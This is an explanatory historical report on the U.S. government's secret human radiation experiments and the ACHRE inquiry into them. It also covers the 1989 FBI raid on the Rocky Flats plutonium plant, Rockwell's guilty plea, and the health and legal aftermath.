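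| University of California | Some perhaps nothing; others that it resembled substances doctors had used to control growth | Real for Albert Stevens and Elmer Allen, who both lived long enough to develop cancer from it |
| Rochester | Nothing | Uncertain; most had serious chronic illnesses, but a few lived for more than 20 years |

The plutonium could cause cancer ten or twenty years later, though nobody expected it to make the patients ill right away. The researchers tried to limit the cancer risk by choosing people who seemed unlikely to live that long. At Chicago, where the doses were highest, they selected patients carefully. Elsewhere, some patients lived far longer than ten years, and doctors had misdiagnosed others. ACHRE could not determine whether the plutonium had physically harmed anyone, although at least two survivors and one exhumed body showed slight bone changes.

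The uranium injections at Rochester were more dangerous, because the experiment was designed to find the lowest dose that caused detectable harm. The doctors reported such harm in the sixth patient. Between 1953 and 1957, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital injected 11 dying patients with comparable or higher doses of uranium. They wanted data for worker safety standards and hoped to find a substance that would collect in brain tumors. At least three of the patients had kidney damage when they died. One of the three was an accident victim who arrived unconscious and whom the hospital never identified, so neither he nor his family could have consented.

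The polonium patients may have been an exception, since they reportedly volunteered after someone explained "the general problem" to them. ACHRE judged the other injections unethical, even though the plutonium results still help protect nuclear workers. It accepted that security might have required hiding the name of the substance. But researchers could have asked for volunteers without naming it, and some members of the public wrote to the AEC to volunteer for radiation research.

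In 1973 the AEC arranged follow-up studies of the surviving plutonium patients and did not tell two of them why. Its officials told Allen's doctor, and relatives of patients who had died, that the studies concerned past medical treatment. ACHRE argued that officials would hardly have lied if the patients had knowingly agreed to the experiment. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because officials misled Allen's doctor even though two doctors had certified that Allen understood the procedure was experimental and had consented to it. The officials may simply have wanted to avoid publicity.

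### Cancer patients, children and prisoners

In total-body irradiation, doctors expose a patient's whole body to X-rays or gamma rays. By the 1940s it was an accepted treatment for widespread, radiation-sensitive cancers such as leukemia. Some doctors also tried it on resistant cancers of the breast, lung and colon. ACHRE's *What is TBI* explains that this failed because a dose large enough to shrink these tumors could also destroy the bone marrow, which makes blood cells, and the patient could then die of bleeding or infection. Moderate damage to the marrow begins at about 125 rads.

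From the Second World War to the early 1970s, the government used patients receiving this treatment to learn how radiation might affect people in a nuclear war. At Oak Ridge, nearly 200 cancer patients received doses of up to 200 rads. The Defense Department funded the last and best-known series, at the University of Cincinnati. *Radiation Effects in Man* (Saenger, Silberstein and colleagues, 1971) reported to the Defense Nuclear Agency on the physical and psychological effects of irradiation, and was marked unclassified.

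These experiments are harder to judge than the injections because the patients might have benefited. In the 1950s, doctors had few other treatments for resistant cancers. But some patients developed radiation sickness and died soon after treatment. ACHRE did not have time to examine each person's medical history, so it could not say whether the radiation had hastened their deaths. It also did not settle whether the doctors had told patients that the treatment was controversial for their type of tumor.

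Tracer studies usually involved far less radiation. Researchers added a small amount of a radioactive form of an element to a person's food and followed it through the body. At the Fernald State School in Waltham, Massachusetts, which was unrelated to the Fernald uranium plant in Ohio, scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology fed radioactive iron and calcium to boys with intellectual disabilities. According to the textbook *Military Medical Ethics*, more than 70 boys took part, and the AEC and Quaker Oats sponsored the studies. The letters asking parents for permission did not mention radioactivity. ACHRE thought the boys had been wronged but did not find that the studies had injured them.

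Some tracer studies of children carried more risk. In experiments with iodine-131, ACHRE estimated that about 500 subjects had faced more than minimal risk, which it defined as at least one extra cancer per 1,000 people. It expected 1.3 extra thyroid cancers in the whole group:

$$\frac{1.3}{500} = 2.6 \text{ per } 1{,}000$$

Doctors can cure more than 90 percent of thyroid cancers, so these studies probably did not cause any early deaths. The effects of a Vanderbilt University study in the late 1940s, in which researchers gave radioactive iron to about 800 pregnant women, are less certain. A follow-up found signs of extra cancer among their children, but the number of cases was small and nobody knew exactly how much iron the women had received.

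Researchers also irradiated the testicles of 131 healthy prisoners in Oregon and Washington State to learn what radiation would do to people such as astronauts. ACHRE noted that no other group of research subjects had been exposed to these risks before or since. Researchers then were more likely to ask for consent from healthy people than from patients, but a prisoner's consent is less free than other people's. ACHRE did not determine whether the prisoners were harmed.

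The AEC did have a system for limiting risk. From 1947 it required private institutions that wanted its radioactive materials for use in people to set up a review committee including at least three people with relevant medical or radiation safety expertise. An AEC subcommittee then reviewed the applications. The system was widely used, and it helps explain why most tracer doses were low. But it was meant mainly to check doses, and it did not enforce consent. ACHRE found no similar system for radiation from external machines, the kind used on the cancer patients and prisoners.

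The deadliest case that ACHRE reviewed was an observational study rather than an experiment in the usual sense. Government researchers studied the health of uranium miners while the men breathed radon, a radioactive gas, at levels already known to be hazardous. The government did not require mine owners to ventilate the mines, and it did not adequately warn the men. ACHRE described the physical harm from most experiments as slight, but at least several hundred of the miners died of lung cancer caused by their exposure.

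### How the AEC decided to keep the injections secret

In December 1946, just before the AEC took over the weapons complex, Hymer Friedell, former deputy medical director of the Manhattan Project, recommended releasing a report on two of the Chicago plutonium patients. He argued that the report contained only what the existing declassification guide allowed. ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction* traces what happened to his proposal through the AEC's internal papers.

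On February 28, 1947, an AEC declassification officer rejected the report. The officer thought that the patients had probably consented, but the report did not say so, and its "coldly scientific manner" would have a very poor effect on the public. Without the right legal documents, the researchers and the government were open to "a devastating lawsuit". ACHRE could not tell why the officer said the patients had probably consented. The officer may have believed it, or may have written it for the files in case someone sued.

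Major Brundage, who headed the AEC's Medical Division, agreed on March 19 that releasing the report would be unwise. His main reason was the "medical legal aspects" of giving people plutonium. He added that the AEC was not supplying plutonium to outside researchers, so they did not need the report. On March 31 the AEC classified it as "Restricted", which was then a low grade of secrecy, separate from Restricted Data.

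The refusal became a general policy on April 17, when Colonel O. G. Haywood sent a memo titled "Medical Experiments on Humans" to H. A. Fidler, who ran declassification. This is the memo about public opinion and "legal suits" that became public in 1994. Haywood wanted documents on such work marked "secret", a higher grade than the Chicago report had received, but he did not argue that the information would help an enemy.

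The staff then had to decide what counted as an experiment. According to ACHRE, Fidler recorded in May that his reviewers were applying the term even to routine checks on plant workers and to accidental exposures. Colonel Cooney, one of the officers who had objected to releasing the Chicago report, said that only deliberate experiments needed to be secret. But the following February, Harold Hodge, a pharmacologist at Rochester, was still trying to get a chapter past the reviewers, protesting that none of it was human experimentation unless measuring a man's height counted.

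In July 1947 Hoylande Young, the declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, asked the AEC to reconsider. The laboratory's biology and health directors, one of whom had helped write the Chicago report, saw no danger to the national interest in publishing it. The AEC still refused, saying that "the material was not given for therapeutic reasons". This reply shows that officials knew the injections had not been treatment, but it does not address the directors' point about the national interest.

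In September the AEC's acting medical adviser, Albert Holland, proposed to extend this approach to health information in general. Under his plan, any document with information about "known medical or public health hazards" would be confidential. Medical papers could be unclassified only if, among other conditions, they would not cause "mass hysteria" or lead to claims against the AEC. Until at least April 1949, the AEC's public relations and insurance staff reviewed medical research reports before release. The insurance staff were willing to release one paper but warned that it "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees.

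While this was going on, the AEC was telling the public that it limited secrecy to matters of national security.

Such direct evidence of why officials kept something secret is rare. ACHRE itself raised one possible defense of them, which is that some may have thought a public outcry would weaken the weapons program and endanger the country. On that view, public relations was part of national security. Some officials probably did believe this, but it does not explain why the insurance staff needed to see medical papers, and it would justify hiding almost any mistake the AEC made.

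The AEC's scientists still needed the plutonium data. In 1950 Wright Langham of the Los Alamos laboratory and the Rochester doctors wrote a full report on the injections, which the AEC classified as confidential and gave to only a few people. Plutonium safety rules relied on the report, but the public could not obtain it until 1971, when the scientist Patricia Durbin persuaded officials to lower its classification.

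### A consent rule that few researchers saw

The AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, responded to the injections by setting conditions for future research. In a letter of April 1947, he required some expectation that an experiment might help the patient. He also required at least two doctors to certify in writing what they had told the patient, and that the patient had understood it and was willing to proceed. In a second letter that November, he asked for "informed consent in writing". These conditions were strict for a time when doctors often experimented on patients without telling them.

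But Wilson's rules also made past experiments that had broken them less likely to become public. The AEC's Medical Board of Review had discussed consent in 1947 because officials had asked when secret experiments could be declassified. Under Wilson's letters, the AEC could release reports only on experiments that had met the new conditions. The 17 plutonium injections before April 1947 met neither the condition on consent nor the one on benefit, so the reports on them stayed secret.

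Few researchers seem to have known about the letters. ACHRE found no sign that the AEC wrote the conditions into its research contracts or included them in the material it sent to doctors who ordered radioactive isotopes. Scientists at the AEC's own laboratories later wrote to ask what the policy on human experiments was, which suggests that nobody had told them.

ACHRE found one case in which doctors apparently provided the certificate that Wilson wanted. Elmer Allen, the last plutonium patient, received his injection in July 1947, after the first letter, and two doctors certified his consent. They probably did not tell him that he had no prospect of benefiting. The injection itself broke the rule that research should offer the patient some hope of benefit.

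The Defense Department was even more secretive about its rules. In February 1953, Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson adopted the Nuremberg Code, which American judges had set out in 1947 when they convicted Nazi doctors, for research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. The code begins by requiring voluntary consent. Wilson's memo was Top Secret. The Army issued an unclassified version that June, but when its surgeon general later sent the principles to contractors, he called them a "nonmandatory guide". The government had no comprehensive policy requiring consent from every research subject until 1974.

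### Concealment without classification

ACHRE found that after about 1950, the government very rarely classified the existence of human radiation research. A 1951 executive order limited classification to national security matters, and in 1955 the AEC's medical advisers reported that less than 5 percent of its medical program was classified. The AEC's isotope office publicly advertised the success of research on people.

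Much of the information still did not reach the public. Two months before the advisers wrote their report, George LeRoy, a medical school dean who advised the AEC on bomb test research, told a Senate subcommittee that a considerable amount of information had not reached doctors and scientists "for one reason or another". In 1951 the Air Force's surgeon general had circulated a panel's conclusions on whole-body radiation with a note that they were not classified but "should not be given general publicity". Such an instruction has much the same effect as classification, but nobody has to justify it or review it later.

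Some officials lied. The AEC at times denied that it carried out human experiments, even though its isotope office was promoting them, and ACHRE could not work out why. Researchers measuring fallout in human bone used a cover story to collect the bones of stillborn infants. Those involved told themselves that this was not really deceit because part of the story was true. ACHRE found written evidence that officials kept the sampling quiet for public relations reasons, but it had trouble finding any security reason from the time, and surviving participants could not think of one.

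The documents ACHRE released in December 1994 contain other examples. Deseret News reported that scientists who collected animal milk and human urine downwind of the bomb tests called their work "nutritional studies". Others tried to remove research subjects' initials from test results so that people could not identify themselves and sue. Officials tried to suppress a study that showed the radiation standards for government workers had been inadequate, because they feared "a shattering effect on the morale of the employees".

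Missing records made it harder to find out what had happened. ACHRE's *The Records of Our Past* lists gaps at nearly every agency involved. The Department of Energy could find only fragments of the records from the insurance and declassification offices that had reviewed human research. Staff had purged the files of the AEC's intelligence division in the 1970s and as late as 1989. The Department of Veterans Affairs knew it had once kept confidential files in case veterans filed claims over radiation, but nobody could establish what was in them. In 1973, CIA Director Richard Helms had ordered the destruction of records on the agency's MKULTRA mind-control experiments. The CIA concluded that those experiments had probably not involved radiation, and ACHRE found no evidence that they had.

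Most of these losses were probably innocent, since agencies routinely destroy old files. ACHRE assumed that this explained the great majority of cases, but often nobody could check because the lists of what had been destroyed were missing too. A secret program's files may be the only account of what was done to people, and ACHRE found that officials had often given too little thought to keeping them.

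### Why the story broke in 1993

Newspapers had already reported the plutonium injections in the 1970s, after the AEC's own inquiry. In 1986 Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts published a congressional staff report on experiments involving about 700 people, including the plutonium patients and the prisoners. He objected that researchers had used captive groups whom they might have considered "expendable". Spicer writes in *Fallout from Government-Sponsored Radiation Research* that the experiments were "virtually ignored" after Markey's hearings.

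In November 1993 the *Albuquerque Tribune* published reporter Eileen Welsome's investigation of the plutonium injections. She had spent years identifying patients whom the official reports listed only by code, so readers learned their names and about their families. The Department of Energy was already reviewing its secret files as part of an openness policy, and an aide had warned Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary that the articles were coming. O'Leary confirmed in early December that the experiments had taken place, and on December 28 she called for the government to consider compensating people who had been harmed.

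Spicer finds it curious that the story drew so much attention when Markey's had not. The names Welsome published surely helped, and so did the end of the Cold War, but O'Leary's response was probably just as important, because a member of the cabinet had admitted that the government might owe people something. Her department set up a telephone line for anyone who thought they had been an experimental subject and assigned three people to it, expecting a few dozen calls a day. It received more than 2,000 in the first week, and by early January there were 6,000 to 10,000 a day. Many callers had not been involved in the experiments, but the records contained so few names that they had no other way to find out.

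### What ACHRE did

Thirteen of ACHRE's 14 members were experts in fields such as medicine, ethics, history and law, and the other represented the general public. President Clinton asked them to find out what had happened between 1944 and 1974 and to recommend how to prevent it from happening again. They also had to judge whether the experiments had met the ethical and scientific standards of their time and of the 1990s, according to the abstract of ACHRE's final report.

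Clinton ordered agencies to hand over any relevant document, secret or not. The committee held 16 public meetings, heard more than 200 witnesses, and reviewed hundreds of thousands of documents, some of which agencies declassified at its request. It found little information on most of the experiments, and the records usually lacked the subjects' names or doses. It therefore studied eight types of case in depth instead of trying to judge all 4,000 experiments.

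The committee applied three kinds of standards: basic moral principles accepted then and now, the agencies' own policies, and the professional ethics of the period. It also distinguished between harming people and wronging them, since a person whom researchers use without consent has been wronged even if uninjured. ACHRE based its proposed remedies on this distinction.

| Circumstances | Proposed remedy | Who qualified |
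| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials hid information to avoid embarrassment or liability, and so prevented people from pursuing a grievance | Apology and compensation, including for relatives | The 18 plutonium patients, a patient injected with zirconium, and several people in wartime total-body irradiation experiments |
| The experiment offered no medical benefit, or doctors presented a controversial treatment as standard, and it caused physical injury | Apology and compensation | Nobody yet; possible cases included prisoners, uranium patients, children given iodine-131 and later total-body irradiation patients |
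| The experiment offered no medical benefit, and researchers lacked proper consent or chose their subjects unjustly | Apology | The boys at the Fernald School |

The first group did not have to prove physical injury. ACHRE thought hiding the experiments had done enough damage to justify payment, because the subjects had lost the chance to seek justice while they were alive.

ACHRE also warned that secret human research was still legal in 1995 and that agencies could sometimes waive consent for it. It recommended banning such waivers and requiring a panel of outside experts and citizens with security clearances to approve any classified research on people. The American Institute of Physics's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) notes that ACHRE gave "a qualified yes" when asked whether similar abuses could happen again. According to the Department of Energy, the government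 later said it had adopted most of the committee's 18 recommendations.

### Was ACHRE too lenient?

Critics accused ACHRE of going too easy on the people responsible. It did hold officials and doctors accountable for the injections, and called them "blameworthy" for failing to protect people in research that could not help them. But it addressed only what the federal government owed the victims and proposed no penalties for individuals. It also found no subjects who needed to be notified for their health. It considered notification only where the extra risk of a fatal cancer was at least 1 in 1,000 and more than a tenth of the normal risk for that organ, and where early detection would do more good than harm. These criteria make sense medically, but ACHRE gave no weight to a person's interest in simply knowing what had been done to him.

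ACHRE had good reasons for caution. In the 1940s and 1950s, doctors commonly used patients in research without asking them, so it is hard to single out one doctor for doing so. The records rarely showed what a particular patient had been told. The committee lacked the time to examine every subject's medical history, so it could not say who had been injured.

These reasons do not apply equally to everyone. The Los Angeles Times (1995) said it was perhaps unfair to judge people by modern ethics, but noted that agencies had broken the rules of their own day. Many doctors had probably never seen those rules, so it would be unfair to blame them for violating the 1947 letters in particular. The officials who wrote the rules, failed to distribute them, and then kept the injections secret had no such excuse. Their memos survive, with names and dates, so ACHRE could have judged them individually without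 knowing more about the patients.

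## Why did the FBI raid Rocky Flats, and what did the case establish?

FBI and EPA agents raided Rocky Flats on June 6, 1989, because they believed that the plant was handling hazardous waste illegally and that its owner and operator were hiding this. In 1992 the operator, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals and concluded that the most alarming suspicion, secret burning of radioactive waste, was wrong. Later studies found little measurable harm among the plant's neighbors, but most of the evidence from the case is still closed to the public.

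### Fires and leaking drums

Plutonium metal catches fire easily, especially as shavings, so workers at Rocky Flats shaped it inside gloveboxes, sealed cabinets with built-in gloves. In September 1957 a glovebox fire in Building 71 burned through filters that normally kept plutonium out of the exhaust stack and caused $818,600 of damage, by the Department of Energy's estimate. The next year the plant installed an incinerator for plutonium-contaminated waste in the same building, later renumbered 771. In 1961 the AEC gave the plant a special trophy for nearly 15 million hours of work without a disabling injury, a record that did not account for releases from the site.

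The plant's waste drums failed gradually. According to *This Place Is a Dump*, an article in the Denver weekly *Westword*, plant managers had hoped to dump waste at sea, but that became politically unacceptable. Dow Chemical, which ran the plant until 1975, bought many of its drums secondhand and reused them several times. Corrosive liquids ate through the metal, and trapped gas made the drums swell. Staff found leaks in one field in 1959, and by the late 1960s roughly 5,000 gallons of contaminated oil had soaked into the ground there.

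A much larger fire in May 1969 led activists to press the government for information. Scientists outside the AEC, including the Boulder chemist Edward Martell, took their own soil samples. Westword's *Bombs Away* reports that they found plutonium at more than 200 times the normal level for Colorado. The AEC had assured the public that the fire released very little plutonium, which was probably true. But most of what the scientists found seems to have come from the drum field, which the AEC did not acknowledge until 1970.

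Outsiders could check the AEC's assurances at Rocky Flats because plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. More than 99.9 percent of the plutonium that leaked in 1959 had not yet decayed when Martell took his samples. At Hanford, by contrast, the iodine-131 disappeared within months of each release.

### From Jim Stone's documents to the raid

In 1986, the year Rockwell laid him off, Rocky Flats engineer Jim Stone gave the FBI documents about the company's practices. The FBI opened a criminal investigation in May 1987, according to Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992), which later heard the evidence. In December 1988 agents flew over the plant at night with an infrared camera. They thought the images showed heat from the Building 771 incinerator, which DOE had ordered shut down that month.

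Much of the other evidence was already in the files of the Colorado health department. Any site that stores or treats hazardous waste needs a permit under the federal hazardous waste law, and DOE and Rockwell had filed applications for one. The grand jurors wrote that the FBI relied mainly on these applications and related papers to justify the raid. State officials had known of violations since November 1985 and had not pursued criminal charges, so classification cannot explain why those violations continued.

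FBI agent Jon Lipsky and his EPA counterpart, William Smith, made their case for a search warrant in a 116-page sworn affidavit. According to A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado, an online history, they claimed that DOE and Rockwell knew the plant was in poor condition and deliberately hid this from the public. By this account, DOE knew the plant was breaking the law but still paid Rockwell performance bonuses and assured neighbors that the plant obeyed the law.

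The raid yielded 135 boxes of records from the plant and 49 from DOE's offices in Albuquerque, according to the Alliance of Nuclear Workers Advocacy Groups' *Petition for Disclosure of Certain Documents* (2019), in which seven citizens' groups asked a court to release the records. Investigators eventually gathered more than 760 boxes and reviewed about 3.5 million pages.

The grand jurors described why DOE knew so little about the plant it owned. When a new DOE manager arrived in 1985, only two of the about 55 DOE employees there worked on environmental and safety matters, both part-time. DOE got its environmental information from Rockwell and passed it on to the public. Rockwell often drafted DOE's letters to regulators and reporters, and DOE staff retyped them on DOE letterhead. The new manager signed a long hazardous waste application in his first week without reading any of it. DOE also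 refused nearly all EPA and state requests to inspect the plant, citing "national security" or a lack of jurisdiction.

The bonuses also discouraged compliance. The jurors wrote that from 1985 to 1989, DOE left environmental compliance off the criteria for Rockwell's performance awards, which ran into the millions of dollars. Rockwell could earn these awards most easily by concentrating on weapons production. DOE's regional office told Rockwell to obey the law but did not budget the money Rockwell said it needed to do so.

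These are a grand jury's allegations. No defense lawyer had a chance to answer them, and prosecutors told the jurors that some of their statements lacked evidence. The staffing claim has some independent support because congressional investigators reached a similar figure from documents in the case.

### What Rockwell admitted

The 23 Colorado residents on the grand jury met for a week each month for two years. They heard 110 witnesses and saw more than 2,000 exhibits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Showdown at Rocky Flats*. On March 26, 1992, Rockwell pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanors under the hazardous waste law and the Clean Water Act.

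Several of the charges involved "pondcrete", blocks that Rockwell made by mixing sludge from the plant's waste ponds with cement. Workers stacked thousands of these blocks outdoors, including some that never hardened. One worker testified that he had repeatedly warned his foreman about leaks, and that the foreman told him to cap soft blocks with concrete to fool inspectors. A DOE inspector testified that after he reported leaking blocks, Rockwell's plant manager built a fence to keep him away from them.

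Another charge concerned chromic acid that spilled into the plant's sewage system in February 1989. Workers sprayed the contaminated water over frozen fields, and it ran off into creeks. The grand jurors suspected that managers allowed this to avoid publicity.

The plea covered only part of what the investigators and jurors had looked at.

| Matter | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Illegal storage of pondcrete and other waste sludge | Rockwell pleaded guilty |
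| Treating and storing waste in a pond that was supposed to be closed | Rockwell pleaded guilty |
| The chromic acid spill, illegal discharges and spraying of wastewater | Rockwell pleaded guilty |
| Burning hazardous waste in the Building 771 incinerator without a permit | Prosecutors said it had happened but brought no charge |
| Secret burning there after the December 1988 shutdown order | Prosecutors concluded that it had not happened |
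| Radioactive discharges into streams | Prosecutors told the jurors that no federal law prohibited them |
| A conspiracy between DOE and Rockwell to break environmental laws | The grand jury alleged it, but no court tried the claim |
| Danger to the health of workers or residents | The grand jury did not investigate it |

In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Water Act did not cover radioactive materials that the AEC regulated. The grand jurors heard testimony that radioactive material had reached drinking water supplies, but an assistant U.S. attorney advised them that they could not indict anyone for it. The charges therefore dealt more with the plant's chemical waste and paperwork than with the plutonium that worried its neighbors most.

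### The incinerator

One allegation was that Rockwell had burned hazardous waste for years without a permit in the incinerator in Building 771. DOE had claimed that the incinerator needed no permit because it recovered plutonium from the ash. In a memorandum to the sentencing judge, prosecutors called this claim spurious, because the incinerator had recovered no plutonium since at least 1980. They agreed that Rockwell had treated hazardous waste there, but did not charge the company because DOE had endorsed and directed the practice "at a broad institutional level".

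The second allegation was that Rockwell had secretly kept running the incinerator after the shutdown order. This "midnight burning" would have mattered much more to people living nearby, but after years of investigation the prosecution team concluded that it had not happened. Hassler (1994), in *Congressional Oversight of Federal Environmental Prosecutions*, writes that the lead prosecutors from Denver and Washington and the lead EPA agent all rejected the allegation. Among the principal investigators, only Lipsky still believed it.

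Hassler worked on the case for the Justice Department in 1990 and 1991, so he was defending his own team. But the team included Kenneth Fimberg, the lead Denver prosecutor, who pushed harder than his colleagues for a tough settlement and had good reason to use the allegation if he could prove it. The congressional subcommittee that later investigated the case said there was evidence of secret burning during a phased shutdown, but according to Hassler it cited nothing significant beyond Lipsky's opinion. An infrared image shows heat, which does not prove that anyone was burning waste. The secret burning probably did not happen.

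### Why prosecutors charged no individuals

By August 1991 the grand jurors wanted to indict five Rockwell managers and three DOE managers, along with Rockwell and EG&G, which had replaced it. They also wanted to recommend closing the plant. Their foreman, Wes McKinley, a rancher, said that the government prosecuted small companies for environmental crimes and should not spare large ones. The jurors rejected government employees' defenses that they were immune, had not personally directed the illegal work, or had relied on bad legal advice.

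The grand jurors did not know that prosecutors had been negotiating a plea with Rockwell for nine months. When U.S. Attorney Mike Norton told them in November, they refused to approve the charges and began writing their own indictments and report. An indictment needs a prosecutor's signature, but Norton refused to sign theirs and filed the agreed charges against Rockwell himself. In return for Rockwell's plea, the government promised not to bring further environmental charges over Rocky Flats against the company or its officers, directors or employees (Calhoun, 2012, *Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant deal between Rockwell and feds turns twenty*).

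Fimberg explained the decision to Congress later that year. He said he had expected to find rogue employees secretly burying waste, but found an institutional culture that neither Congress nor the regulators had challenged. It seemed unfair to prosecute one person for behaving as everyone around him did. "How do you indict a culture?" he asked. Some of the violations were also unavoidable while the plant operated, because there was no legal way to treat or dispose of waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous, and Congress kept funding the plants that produced it.

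Representative Howard Wolpe, who chaired the subcommittee, replied that this came close to the defense Nazi officials offered at Nuremberg. He argued that a culture consists of people making choices, and that the law cannot change a culture if the culture excuses those people. His counsel, Edith Holleman, asked why prosecutors had not charged anyone with lying, for example about the claim that the incinerator recovered plutonium.

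Fimberg's argument is convincing for the storage of waste that had nowhere else to go, but not for the individual acts of concealment that witnesses described. If they were right, a foreman told workers to disguise soft blocks and a manager fenced out an inspector, and a shortage of disposal sites didn't require either act. A jury still might not have convicted anyone, since few plant employees cooperated with the investigation.

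Norton insisted that the plea had not prevented any individual indictments. Fimberg at first said much the same, but later conceded that without the settlement prosecutors would have "wrestled further" over individual charges. The plea also ruled out environmental charges against employees even if better evidence turned up. Both points make it hard to accept that the government gave up nothing.

### The quarrel in Congress

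In its January 1993 report, the subcommittee accused the prosecutors of bargaining away "the truth". It said that officials in Washington attached little importance to environmental crimes, and that the fine was $4 million less than Rockwell had earned at Rocky Flats from 1987 to 1989. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant* reported this comparison, which means that Rockwell earned about $22.5 million and paid roughly four-fifths of that in the fine.

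Prosecutors, however, emphasized that the fine was four times the previous record for hazardous waste and that, for the first time, a DOE contractor had to pay its own fine instead of passing it to taxpayers. Hassler notes that even a $5 million fine would have been $4.9 million more than the largest earlier fine at a DOE site. No other U.S. attorney had brought a comparable case against a weapons plant, although Fimberg thought Hanford and Savannah River were worse.

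The subcommittee made a serious error in its account of how the fine came about. It contrasted the lead Denver prosecutor, who wanted $20 million or more, with Washington officials who supposedly would have settled for $1 million to $6 million. Hassler shows that the lowest figure came from a second Denver prosecutor, whom the subcommittee had mistaken for a Washington employee.

| Prosecutor | Settlement sought |
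| --- | --- |
| Denver, first attorney | $21–28 million |
| Washington, first attorney | $6 million |
| Washington, second attorney | $4 million |
| Denver, second attorney | $1 million |

The widest disagreement was thus inside the Denver office, which weakens the claim that Washington forced the fine down. Washington did overrule Denver on whether the grand jury could publish a report. The whole prosecution team wanted one, but senior Justice Department officials forbade it in November 1991, on the grounds that the law allowed such reports only on organized crime. When Fimberg then put some of the jurors' themes into the sentencing memorandum, Peter Murtha, a department lawyer on the team, warned his superiors that the tone was too harsh. He feared that readers would ask why no individuals had been prosecuted and whether the fine was large enough.

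The public memorandum kept some of Fimberg's language. It described a DOE culture of "general disdain for and hostility to outside regulation", and said that DOE's local office had identified with Rockwell instead of regulating it. The Justice Department reviewed its own conduct in 1994 and found that the plea was a proper use of its discretion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Dept. Replies to Criticism of Its Role in Rocky Flats*. Wolpe said "What would you expect?" about the department's finding in its own favor.

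### How the evidence stayed closed

The jurors gave their report to Judge Sherman Finesilver in March 1992, and he sealed it that September. He said it did not meet the legal standard for such reports and that the evidence did not support it. Five days later Westword published excerpts. Finesilver called for an investigation of the leak, and in December the Justice Department told the jurors they were under investigation. In January 1993 Finesilver released an edited version with the prosecutors' comments. The missing passages have since circulated in an unofficial copy.

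Grand jury secrecy is separate from classification. A grand jury hears only the prosecutor's side, so secrecy protects people who are accused by witnesses but never charged. The jurors' report named people who would never get a trial to defend themselves, and even Holleman thought it was not publishable as written. But the jurors had written it without legal help because the Justice Department would not let prosecutors assist them.

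Much of what a grand jury hears normally comes out at trial, but Rockwell's plea meant there was no trial, so the evidence stayed secret. The secrecy rules also covered ordinary business records from long before the investigation. In their 2019 petition, the citizens' groups argued that these records should be available because releasing them would not reveal what the jurors had said or done. They cited a federal appeals court's warning that a company could otherwise hide incriminating documents by handing them to a grand jury.

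### Did the plant harm people nearby?

The criminal case did not establish whether Rocky Flats had harmed the health of people outside the plant. Prosecutors said that the conduct Rockwell had admitted caused no health effects beyond the plant's boundary, but that they had not carried out a broad health study. Plutonium is mainly dangerous when people inhale it as dust, because its radiation travels only a tiny distance and damages the lungs and other organs where the particles lodge.

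In the 1990s, Colorado ran the Rocky Flats Toxicologic Review and Dose Reconstruction project. Its 1992 report on past operations described a considerable effort to find accidents that the plant had never made public. The researchers eventually attributed most of the public's plutonium exposure to the 1957 fire and to dust from the drum field, and much less to the 1969 fire. They estimated that the added lifetime risk of cancer was well below 1 in 1,000, even for a hypothetical laborer who spent decades outdoors near the plant.

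No study of neighbors could detect a risk that small. About 400 in every 1,000 Americans develop cancer at some point, so an added risk of 1 in 1,000 would change the rate by a factor of

$$\frac{401}{400} = 1.0025$$

Some researchers reported a larger effect. In 1981 Carl Johnson, the county health director, found that cancer was 24 percent more common among men and 10 percent more common among women in the most contaminated suburbs than in uncontaminated ones. Kenny Crump and colleagues reexamined the pattern in 1987 and found that it matched distance from central Denver, where cancer rates were higher anyway, more closely than distance from the plant. The state later compared communities around Rocky Flats with the rest of metropolitan Denver from 1990 to 2014 and found no overall excess of cancer. That comparison is weak because it includes people who moved in after production stopped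 and misses those who moved away.

Workers received much higher doses than neighbors. Brown and colleagues compared 180 Rocky Flats workers who had died of lung cancer with 720 who had not, and in 2004 reported a higher risk among those with the largest lung doses from inhaled material. The evidence of harm is therefore stronger for workers than for neighbors. For neighbors, the dose estimates are more informative than the cancer counts, but their accuracy depends on how well researchers reconstructed a fire and dust storms from decades earlier.

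### The civil suits

Nearby property owners sued Dow and Rockwell in 1990. They claimed that plutonium had contaminated their land and lowered its value, so they did not have to prove that anyone was ill. A jury found for them in 2006, and with interest the judgment came to about $926 million. An appeals court overturned it in 2010 because the trial court had not required the jury to find actual damage to the property. In 2015 the same appeals court let the owners pursue their claim under Colorado law. The companies settled the next year for $375 million, which taxpayers paid, as they had at Fernald and Hanford.

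Stone sued Rockwell under the False Claims Act, which lets a private citizen sue a company for defrauding the government and keep a share of what the government recovers. He argued that Rockwell had claimed its performance bonuses while hiding environmental violations. In 1999 a jury agreed in part, finding that Rockwell had made false claims between April 1987 and September 1988. It set the damages at about $1.4 million, which the law tripled to $4.2 million.

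In *Rockwell International Corp. v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court took away Stone's share of the award. News reports had already made the allegations public, so he could collect only if he was an "original source" with direct knowledge of the fraud. In the early 1980s, Stone had predicted that pondcrete blocks would fail because of a flaw in the piping that removed sludge from the ponds. They failed after he had left, because a foreman had used too little cement. The Court held that Stone's prediction did not count as knowledge, but it let the government keep its award. The civil verdict matters to the criminal case because it tied Rockwell's bonuses to false statements, the kind of offense that Holleman thought prosecutors had neglected.

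### The site today

Rocky Flats never resumed production after 1989. In 1995 DOE expected the cleanup to take 65 years and cost $37 billion. It later agreed on a much faster and cheaper plan with the contractor Kaiser-Hill, which declared the work complete in October 2005, according to GAO's *Nuclear Cleanup of Rocky Flats* (2006). Exchange Monitor's *Groups Want Information on Closure of Rocky Flats Weapons Plant* reports that about 1,300 acres at the center remain closed to the public. The surrounding 5,237 acres became a national wildlife refuge, where trails opened in September 2018.

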